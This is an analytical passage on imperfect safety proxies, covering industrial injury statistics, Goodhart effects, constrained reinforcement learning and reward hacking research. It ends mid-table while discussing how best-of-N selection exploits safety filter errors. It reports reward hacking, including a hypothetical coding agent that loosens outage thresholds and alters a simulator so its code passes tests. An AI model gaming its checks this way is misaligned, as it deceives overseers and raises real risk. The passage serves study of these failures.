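Trends over time support the same conclusion. In *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) followed 10,446 facilities that filed accident histories in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. The rate of chemical accidents fell between the two filings, mainly because fewer accidents injured employees and contractors. Accidents with off-site consequences did not decrease, and the facilities' hazard scores rose. The injuries came from chemical accidents, not slips and strains, and off-site consequences are rare enough that a real decline could go undetected. Still,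 someone who tracked only worker injuries would have seen an improvement that did not appear in off-site consequences.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, asked whether the recordable injury rate (TRIR) measures anything reliably. Using monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction organisations over 15 years, they found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths.

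The article gives neither the size of the effect nor the number of deaths, so it is hard to judge how far to rely on this result. It also reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right, because that would require about 109 million full-time workers in each of the 15 years. A figure of 3.26 billion hours, or about 109,000 workers, would be more plausible.

Their argument about chance is on firmer ground, since it needs little more than arithmetic. Suppose injuries occur independently at a steady underlying rate, and a company should expect λ of them in a given period. The probability of exactly N injuries is then given by the Poisson distribution:

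P(N) = λᴺ e^(−λ) / N!

A company with 100 full-time workers that averages one injury a year has a 37% chance of none in a given year, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. It could report a rate of 0 one year and 2 the next without any change in safety. A single injury in 200,000 hours of work is compatible with an underlying rate from 0.18 to 5.66. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time workers for a year.

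Hallowell and colleagues give a made-up example of two companies. One has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The 95% ranges for these rates, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap substantially, so a client choosing a contractor can't safely conclude that the second is nearly twice as safe.

The article's best-known claim is that the injury rate is 96% to 98% random, but that figure is better read as a measure of how poorly past rates predict future ones than as the share of variation due to luck. The researchers fitted statistical models to each company's past injury rates and tested how well the models predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, and reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data. Predictions can fail for reasons other than chance.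 For instance, a company may have taken on more dangerous work, which a model based only on past injury rates would miss.

Chance also makes the finding about deaths harder to interpret. Random noise in a measure weakens its correlation with other measures, so a very noisy injury rate would show little association with deaths even if the same dangers caused both. The study gives managers good reason not to pay bonuses for a one-year fall in the injury rate, but it is much weaker evidence on whether injuries and deaths have separate causes.

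Noise is a smaller problem for a simulated agent, because researchers can run enough episodes to measure its average cost precisely. Even a precise average can be a poor predictor of harms whose causes differ from those of the measured costs.

### Injuries that do predict deaths

The best evidence for a link comes from US mines. Yorio and Moore used federal records for 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012, including 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. They tested whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a death rose with each additional incident. For events this rare, odds and probability are almost the same.

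| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every kind of incident predicted deaths when considered alone, but much of this was because mines with more workers have more incidents and more deaths. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other incidents, a disabling injury still raised the odds of a death by 37%, and a near miss by 2%. The two kinds of ordinary injury, which make up most of a recordable injury rate, no longer predicted deaths. The adjustment may also have removed some real effect, because hours worked are correlated with injuries. Moore and colleagues therefore treat the unadjusted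 and adjusted estimates as upper and lower bounds. For ordinary injuries, these bounds range from no effect to an increase of 10% to 19% per injury.

Near misses predicted deaths when ordinary injuries didn't, probably because the near misses in these records are all dangerous events. Mines must report a specific list of them even if nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, ignitions of gas or dust, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes.

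Severity also mattered when the researchers counted lost days instead of injuries. After adjusting for hours worked, a mine that lost more than 100 working days to injury or restricted duty in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with a mine that lost none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines that lost 17 to 100 days, and not significantly different for those that lost 16 or fewer. Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying others, so the pattern may be weaker in new data.

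Moore and colleagues report that 87% of the deaths in this study occurred one at a time, often in accidents with vehicles or machinery. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, counts as a single fatal event, as does the death of one worker under a truck. So the study shows that severe injuries and dangerous near misses can predict the death of an individual worker, but it includes too few explosions to show whether they also predict explosions.

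### Good management as a common cause

Small injuries and large accidents can be correlated even if they have nothing physically in common. On the view that Elliott and colleagues call "synergies of excellence", competent managers reduce both by training people, fixing what is broken and listening to complaints, and these habits carry over from handrails to pressure valves. Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020) accept part of this view in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, a paper from Britain's workplace safety regulator. They observe that poorly managed organisations tend to manage many things poorly, and that decisions about money and staff can affect both kinds of safety.

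*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence for this view. Trained observers visited work sites at 31 participating utility and construction companies and looked for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as suspended loads and work at height. They recorded how many had a direct control, meaning a safeguard such as a solid barrier or a fall-arrest harness that still works when somebody makes a mistake. Companies with lower past injury rates controlled more of these hazards, and companies that controlled more of them had fewer serious injuries and deaths.

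This is encouraging for the synergies view, particularly because Hallowell also led the study that found no association with deaths. But it links injury rates to deaths only in two steps, and when two things each correlate with a third, they don't necessarily correlate with each other. Tall people tend to weigh more, and people with more body fat tend to weigh more, but tall people do not necessarily have more body fat. The sample was also small. Bayona and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 26 companies, then excluded five because their observers disagreed too often and three as statistical outliers, which left 23 if no company was excluded twice.

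Opponents of the synergies view argue that managers have limited attention and direct it towards whatever their superiors measure. Elliott and colleagues cite the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who warned that focusing on injuries that lead to lost working time can make companies complacent about major hazards. They add that preventing injuries soon lowers compensation costs, while the savings from preventing an explosion are distant and hard to see. The usual example is BP, whose refineries had improving injury rates before the Texas City explosion.

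The two views are compatible. Good management could lower both kinds of accident at most companies, and rewarding managers for low injury rates could still break the connection. If conscientious managers buy better gloves and also replace corroded pipes, companies with fewer hand injuries will tend to have fewer leaks. But if head office starts paying bonuses for fewer hand injuries, a less conscientious manager can buy the gloves without replacing the pipes. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. If the correlation depends on good management, injury rates may help an outsider identify well-run companies, but they are a poor target for managers.

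### Shared causal paths

A small harm is a better proxy when it starts in the same way as the large one. Suppose accidents of kind k begin at a rate λₖ. A fraction qₖ of them end in a small harm and a fraction pₖ in a large one. Then

small harms = Σ λₖqₖ and large harms = Σ λₖpₖ,

where Σ means adding up over all the kinds. If there is only one kind of accident, the number of large harms is always p/q times the number of small ones. This is Heinrich's fixed ratio, and halving λ halves both. With several kinds, the effect on large harms depends on which λₖ has changed, and the total number of small harms doesn't reveal that.

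Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, told Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that he and his colleagues noticed this in the late 1980s. The exposures that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. The causes that Moore and colleagues list for mines show the same thing in numbers. Each column gives the percentage of incidents due to each cause, and a dash means that the cause was not among the ten most common:

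| Cause | Deaths | Permanent disabilities | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Other recordable injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors) | 28.9 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| Machinery | 18.8 | 23.9 | 11.3 | 15.5 | – |
| Slip or fall | 9.8 | 3.0 | 24.7 | 11.6 | – |
| Roof fall | 8.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 73.2 |
| Handling material | – | 46.3 | 33.7 | 34.6 | – |
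| Hand tools | – | 6.9 | 8.8 | 21.2 | – |

Handling material accounted for at most 1.3% of deaths, the share of the tenth most common cause. If mines halved their handling accidents, and each kind of harm from handling fell by half, the injuries in the fifth column would fall by about 17% and deaths by less than 1%. Halving haulage accidents would reduce the same injuries by only 3%, but deaths by 14%. A manager with a bonus for reducing those injuries would therefore do about six times better by halving handling accidents, even though this would prevent very few deaths.

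The table also suggests that disabling injuries may have been the better predictor because they shared more causes with deaths. Haulage and machinery caused 48% of deaths and 39% of disabling injuries, but only about 21% of either kind of ordinary injury. Near misses fit this explanation less well, since nearly three quarters were roof falls, which caused 9% of deaths. Moore and colleagues had too few deaths to model each cause separately, so the explanation is plausible but nobody has tested it on these data.

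Injuries and process safety failures can have different causes. Clay and colleagues describe a worker at a chemical site who apparently fell from a roof after climbing through an unlocked hatch. The fall could have happened in any industry and had no obvious lesson for process safety. At a whisky distillery, a process safety failure released about 2,000 litres of concentrated alcohol through a broken sight glass but hurt nobody.

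In their third case, two employees investigated a chlorine alarm without breathing protection and suffered acute respiratory problems. Water pumps and seals had failed, which let chlorine flow backwards through the water pipes to a tank that was open to the air. The company had done several hazard studies of the plant, but none had identified this route. Here the injuries were a real warning, because more chlorine could have escaped by the same route.

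Even then, fewer injuries would mean less danger only if the company intervened early enough on the path. Valves that stopped the backflow would protect the two workers and also reduce the risk of a larger release, which is λ in the notation above. Masks would protect the workers but would not stop the chlorine from escaping, so they would reduce only q.

A frequent small harm is a useful proxy for a rare large one when both begin with the same events and whatever reduces the small harm acts on those shared events. In a self-driving car, scrapes and fatal crashes may both begin with braking too late. A car that learns to brake earlier will have fewer of both. If it instead learns to swerve more precisely at the last moment, it may have fewer scrapes while still braking as late as before.

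## How training moves danger into what the cost omits

Training leaves a danger in place in the swerving car example. It can also increase danger by teaching behaviour that lowers the recorded cost but makes an unrecorded harm more likely.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot shelves goods in a warehouse where people also work. It earns reward for the goods it handles and incurs a cost of 1 for each minor contact with a person. Nothing in the cost refers to the racks. Under policy A, the robot stacks goods to a normal height and leaves some in the aisles. Under policy B, it stacks them higher to keep the aisles clear, which gives people more room to pass but makes the racks more likely to collapse. A contact does 1 unit of harm and a collapse does 10,000. These figures are invented.

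| Per shift | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 100 | 90 |
| Contacts (the recorded cost) | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of a collapse | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm from contacts | 3 | 1 |
| Expected harm from collapses | 0.1 | 10 |
| True harm | 3.1 | 11 |

With a budget of 4, both policies qualify, and training picks A because it earns more. If the designer cuts the budget to 2 to make the robot safer, only B qualifies. The recorded cost falls from 3 to 1, while true harm more than triples. A short trial would probably not reveal the problem, since B has a 90% chance of getting through 100 shifts without a collapse.

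A Lagrange multiplier gradually produces the same result. With a penalty of λ per contact, A is worth 100 − 3λ and B is worth 90 − λ, so B becomes the better choice once λ passes 5. A exceeds the budget of 2 contacts, so λ rises until B is preferred. If the robot can mix the two policies, it can earn more reward than B by following each on half its shifts, averaging exactly 2 contacts and a reward of 95. Its true harm is then 7.05, still more than double A's.

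B's extra risk of collapse outweighs its two fewer contacts only if a collapse does more than about 2,020 units of harm. If collapses only spilled some boxes, cutting the budget would have been the right decision.

There may also be a safer way to meet the lower budget. Suppose under policy C, the robot stacks low and drives slowly, with a reward of 70, 1 contact and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collapse. Its true harm is 1.1, the lowest of the three. But training favours B, which has the same recorded cost and a higher reward. The budget limits only the number of contacts, leaving the reward to determine how the robot avoids the rest. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as a result of compression. A simple proxy gives the same score to behaviours of very different value, and training pushes the agent towards whichever of them achieves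 that score most easily.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists had already studied a similar problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but may be able to measure only some of them. The worker divides effort among tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost K(t). The employer observes noisy measurements with an average of μ(t) and pays a wage that rises in a straight line with each of them, at rates α, on top of a fixed amount β. The worker chooses t to maximise

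αᵀμ(t) + β − K(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

which is expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus an allowance for risk. Here r is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the noise in the measurements.

The important assumption is that K depends only on total effort, so working harder at one task makes further effort at every other task harder. A higher rate of pay for one task therefore draws effort away from the rest. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for anything that competes with it for effort.

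Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics objected that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to concentrate on what the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Paying factory workers by the piece may lead them to abuse the machines. BP's incentive programmes before the Texas City explosion had the same structure, since they relied on measures of personal safety.

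Penalising contacts works like paying a worker to avoid them. The robot doesn't get tired, but its time and floor space are limited, and it keeps the aisles clear by storing goods higher up, where they are less stable. The multitask result applies to cost budgets whenever reducing the recorded harms and reducing the unrecorded ones require the same limited resource. It doesn't apply when the same behaviour reduces both, as driving slowly might.

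A fixed wage works less well for trained agents, because it relies on people's habit of doing reasonable work without extra pay for each part of it, and an agent trained from scratch has no such habit. If the state of the racks affects neither reward nor cost, training won't teach the robot to look after them. Weaker incentives did help in the example, though, since the budget of 4 led to less harm than the budget of 2.

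Holmstrom and Milgrom also write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", by which they mean restrictions on competing activities, such as a rule against doing personal business on company time. The equivalent in the warehouse would be a limit on the height of stacks, which would rule out B whatever the budget for contacts. Their remark doesn't support cost budgets, because a budget on a measured outcome is more like the pay scheme than the rule.

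### How far omitted attributes can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how far an agent will sacrifice whatever its designer leaves out of its objective. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible level. The person always prefers more of any attribute, but every attribute uses up a shared resource. A robot receives a proxy that covers fewer than L attributes and keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can.

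Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose rack stability is omitted but still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to raise something in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it hasn't finished optimising.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Then optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. These conditions usually hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as there is more of it.

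The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, fully optimising the proxy raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, and utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

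The proof still holds with a cost budget. If the reward covers goods, the cost covers contacts and neither covers stability, the robot can still trade stability for goods while keeping contacts at the limit. The budget protects only the attribute it covers, and only up to the limit. This is consistent with the behavior of the agents in the HASARD tests that used nearly all of their budgets.

The assumption that every attribute uses up the shared resource is the most likely to fail, because some precautions also help with the work and an accident interrupts it. In the warehouse, however, a collapse that stopped work for ten shifts would lower B's average reward per shift by only about 0.9, which is too little to make B unattractive.

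Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. The robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Or the person can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

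### Costs that an agent cannot game

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe to optimise without limit. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and raising one expected reward can never lower the other.

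Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy with slightly wrong weights can still be unhackable, depending on how wrong they are. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen.

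The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, an unhackable pair of reward functions must be either trivial (at least one function gives all policies the same score) or equivalent (both rank all policies identically). The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

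This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. A randomised policy can change these frequencies by small amounts. Unless the same changes are improvements under both functions, some small change will raise one and lower the other.

Expected cost and true harm can both take this form, so the theorem applies to them too. Unless a non-trivial cost ranks every policy exactly as true harm does, there will be a pair like A and B, where the policy with the lower cost does more harm.

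But a budget does not have to rank policies correctly. It only has to exclude the unacceptable ones. If the cost of every event is at least as great as its harm, then

J_H(π) ≤ J_C(π) ≤ d

for every policy within the budget, even if the cost is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. In the warehouse, the designer could add a charge of 0.1 per shift for normal or low stacks and 12 for high ones. A's cost would become 3.1, equal to its harm, and B's would become 13, slightly more than its harm. A budget of 4 would then admit A and exclude B, and a budget of 2 would push the robot towards C. The disadvantage is that the charge also discourages high stacks that are perfectly stable. The designer also has to know that stack height matters.

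Hackability means only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict for this reason. They also prove that when the agent must choose from a finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy is always neither trivial nor equivalent. An operator who lets a robot switch only between a few tested policies may therefore be able to use a much simpler cost.

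### Experiments with stronger optimisation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often more capable agents exploit a flawed proxy reward. They wrote nine proxies across four simulated settings: highway traffic, pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy, using neural networks that varied in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because larger networks learned a qualitatively different strategy.

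In one traffic task, the true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto the highway by slightly slowing the traffic. Larger networks kept the cars they controlled stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but the stopped cars never finished their commutes.

The type of error seems to have mattered. Four of the proxies covered the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of those led to a fall in true reward. The other five measured something different or only part of the road, and four of them led to a fall. The sample is small, but it suggests omissions are more dangerous than wrong weights. One of the failures is also debatable. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure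 because the true goal was to save a poorer patient money.

More precise control and longer training, like larger networks, caused the proxy and true reward to diverge. In traffic, letting the agent control acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both the proxy and the true reward, then lowered the true reward.

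Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true reward in four settings and found a positive correlation in three, even where the agent was exploiting the proxy, so a positive correlation does not rule out exploitation. They also tested three automatic detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

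*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of such correlations. A good proxy correlates with true reward under some ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces lower true reward than the base policy achieves. The paper uses three of the earlier settings, reversing the roles in the glucose task so that patient health is the true goal, and adds a language model trained on human preferences and a simple world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

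| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with a penalty for departing from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone made every agent worse than its base policy, and in traffic the loss was 25 times as large. Limiting how far the agent could depart from ordinary behaviour reversed the result in all five settings. But these figures use the best penalty strength for each setting, which a designer would have trouble finding without measuring true reward.

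Their theorem explains why the penalty helps. Let r be the correlation under the base policy and D a measure of how differently the new policy behaves (the χ² divergence). If both gains are in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)D)].

With r = 0.9 and D = 1, the proxy must improve by more than 0.44 standard deviations before an improvement in true reward is certain. This threshold rises to 4.4 standard deviations when D = 100.

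Rare disasters make r very hard to estimate. If each of the warehouse robot's shifts is one observation, and contacts under policy A follow a Poisson distribution and are independent of collapses, the true correlation between contacts and harm is only about 0.05, because collapses account for nearly all the variation in harm. But 1,000 shifts have a 99% chance of including no collapse. The sample correlation is then exactly 1, and the designer would conclude that the cost is a perfect proxy for harm.

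Even a small error in the reward can change what an agent does. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can earn more. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 10,000 steps, the agent averages 0.01 per step. If a proxy reward mistakenly gives 0.02 per step for an intermediate stage, the agent will stay at that stage permanently.

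*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a hypothetical case that is closer to a safety cost. A utility company evaluates a coding agent by the number of power outages and by the results of simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A capable agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. According to the paper, a designer can usually fix any one such failure after identifying it, but can't list every failure in advance. The paper's formal result relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others. Human preferences are more regular than this, so the theorem may overstate how much detail a safe specification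 needs.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't locate the point where a proxy will break down, and should therefore limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. The sudden changes in Pan and colleagues' experiments support the first claim, since it was hard to predict from the smaller networks what larger ones would do. Limiting optimisation is a reasonable precaution, but developers still wouldn't know where to stop. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound could supply a stopping point if developers knew r.

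### Whether a separate cost prevents exploitation

All of these experiments used a single reward, which leaves open whether a separate cost would have prevented the failures. In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues claimed that a separate cost would prevent such failures in constrained problems in general, not only with their own algorithm.

The claim holds for the kind of exploitation in OpenAI's car example, where high pay outweighs a fixed fine. With a penalty of 6 per contact, the warehouse robot prefers B to A, but it would switch back to A if A's reward rose to 1,000. Under a budget of 2 contacts, it can't average more than that at any level of reward.

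An agent trained with a limit on cost can still exploit anything that both the reward and the cost omit. Under standard conditions, a constrained problem has the same best score as an ordinary problem in which the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, at the right value of λ, so the agent is still maximising a single combined score. For the robot with a budget of 2, that value is 5, and A and B both score 85. Laidlaw and colleagues write that constrained learning "simply shifts the difficulty" of designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Skalse and colleagues list constrained learning as a potential alternative to maximising a reward, but they don't examine whether it avoids this problem.

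The claim therefore holds if the cost is at least as great as the harm for everything the agent might do, the budget represents an acceptable amount of harm, and the agent stays within the budget. Wendl and colleagues' proof for their algorithm, SOOPER, covers only the last condition, and the other two depend on the designer.

SOOPER shows how a safeguard based on cost can increase a danger that the cost omits. The designer supplies a cautious fallback policy that meets the budget under every model of the world the algorithm considers plausible. During an episode, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of future cost, and it switches to the fallback if the total would reach the budget. Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot supplies policy B, which meets a budget of 2 contacts. The robot will then start building high stacks whenever it might touch too many people.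 The contact guarantee will hold in every episode, but each switch will make a collapse more likely.

The cost could include collapses, but this would make SOOPER's guarantee harder to use. In theory, the uncertainty penalty in SOOPER's pessimistic estimate grows with the largest possible cost of a single step. Raising that maximum from 1 to 10,000 could make the penalty up to 10,000 times as large, and the robot might use its fallback almost all the time. The proof also requires the cost to change gradually with the state, but a rack either stands or falls. A cost that rises smoothly with stack height would fit the theory better.

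A hazard that the cost includes may still go unpenalized if the agent learns from predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a specification error, in which the cost omits the hazard, from cost underestimation, in which the cost includes the hazard but the system predicts too little of it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example of underestimation. A safe action has a reward and cost of 0, an unsafe one has a reward and cost of 1, and the cost budget is 0. The agent's learned model has no data on the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Each real violation raises the penalty weight on cost, but the agent multiplies that weight by a predicted cost of 0, so the unsafe action always looks better by 1.

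The endlessly rising penalty would at least alert an engineer that something was wrong. The warehouse robot gives no such warning, because neither the real cost nor the predicted cost includes collapses. Learning the cost from people doesn't solve this problem either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* aims to learn a constraint that is functionally equivalent to the true one, so its protection depends on how close the match is. Selecting for reward can also favor behavior that a learned safety filter wrongly allows.

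A budget on an incomplete cost can cause more harm than no budget. With no budget, the warehouse robot would choose A, which has a true harm of 3.1. The budget of 2 raises the harm to 7.05 if the robot can mix policies and to 11 if it can't. The effect of a real budget depends on whether the most rewarding way to reduce the recorded cost also reduces the other dangers. A designer could check this by lowering the budget in stages and inspecting the racks after each stage.

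## How selecting for reward finds the mistakes of a safety filter

The warehouse robot's cost left out collapsing racks. A safety check can also cover the right danger but misjudge some cases of it. This is normal with language models, because nobody can write a formula that determines whether a paragraph is harmful, so developers train a second model on labelled examples and use it as a filter or a cost. Such a model always makes some mistakes. Its error rate describes typical outputs, so it may not apply to the unusual outputs that a system finds when it searches for the highest reward.

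### Filtering and ranking

One way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it is to generate several and keep the best. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto analyse a version with a safety filter in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. It draws N candidate outputs independently from the language model.
2. It discards every candidate that a learned safety model, the filter, scores below a threshold.
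3. It returns the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward, according to a separate reward model.

If the filter rejects every candidate, the system returns nothing. We can treat the filter as a safety cost that is 1 for a rejected output and 0 for an accepted one, with a budget of 0. The system then stays within budget for every N, so we can't tell from the recorded cost whether its outputs become more dangerous as N grows.

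Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as selecting an unsafe output that passes the filter. They attribute it to two effects. Contamination is the presence of unsafe outputs among those the filter accepts. Amplification is the extra risk when the reward model ranks those unsafe outputs above the safe ones. Amplification can increase with N, but contamination depends on the language model and the filter and doesn't change with N.

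In their simplest example, 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe candidate can. The system returns an unsafe output whenever at least one of these is among the N candidates, so the chance of an unsafe output is at least

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

This is 1% for a single candidate, 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

A better filter only raises the N at which the problem appears. If it let through a tenth as many of these outputs, the chance of an unsafe output would reach 63% at N = 1,000 instead of N = 100. Wachi and colleagues prove that this chance can approach certainty even when the average errors of the filter and the reward model are both arbitrarily small. The N required is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of candidates that are unsafe but accepted.

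### The tail condition

Unsafe outputs don't have to outscore every safe one for this to happen. It is enough that they dominate among the very highest scores. For any score t, let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. Then for every t,

P(unsafe output) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))ᴺ − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))ᴺ.

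The first term is the chance that no accepted safe candidate scores above t. The second is the chance that no accepted candidate, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The difference is the chance that at least one accepted unsafe candidate scores above t and no accepted safe one does, in which case the system returns an unsafe output.

The chance of an unsafe output approaches 1 if there is a threshold t_N for each N such that

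N Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞.

These two products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe accepted candidates above the threshold. As the pool grows, there must be a score above which it almost never contains a safe candidate but contains more and more unsafe ones.

This can happen even if unsafe outputs have much lower scores on average. For example, the condition holds if true rewards are bounded and the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a wider spread for unsafe outputs than for safe ones. If the roles of safe and unsafe outputs are reversed, a larger N makes the system safer by the same reasoning. If the condition holds for only a tenth of prompts, the overall unsafe rate will still eventually be at least about a tenth as N grows.

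Wachi and colleagues illustrate the condition with a toy problem. The filter accepts 39% of candidate outputs that are safe and 1% that are unsafe, as shares of all candidates, and correctly rejects the other 60%. The true reward is 0.8 for a safe accepted output and 0.2 for an unsafe one. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

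As N grew from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe rate rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the system instead chose at random among the accepted candidates, the unsafe rate stayed close to its starting value, so the reward ranking must have caused the increase.

The normal distribution shows how this happened. Among accepted candidates, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by about 29 to 1 at scores above 1, but unsafe ones outnumber safe ones by almost 5,000 to 1 at scores above 1.8. A safe output needs an error of five standard deviations to score above 1.8, while an unsafe one needs an error of 1.6. On average, a pool of 8,192 will contain about 4.5 unsafe candidates above 1.8 and about 0.001 safe ones.

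The result depends on the assumption that the reward model is much less accurate on unsafe outputs. When Wachi and colleagues reduced the spread of the errors on unsafe outputs to 0.2, the unsafe rate fell to zero by N = 32. At a spread of 0.6, the rate reached 0.70 at N = 8,192. The toy problem demonstrates the mechanism, but finding out how often it occurs requires experiments with real reward models.

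### Experiments with language models

For their main experiment, Wachi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to generate 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from three public test sets designed to elicit harmful answers. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the filter and the Beaver model to predict reward. The HarmBench classifier labeled each accepted response as safe or unsafe. It makes mistakes too, so the unsafe rates are approximate. They are also much higher than they would be for ordinary prompts.

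The unsafe rate rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels. This time the rate fell to 6.8%.

The system can return an unsafe response either because the filter accepted no safe candidate or because an unsafe candidate outscored the best safe one. The table shows how much each cause contributed. Totals differ slightly because of rounding.

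| | N = 1 | N = 256 with Beaver | N = 256 with Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe accepted candidate | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
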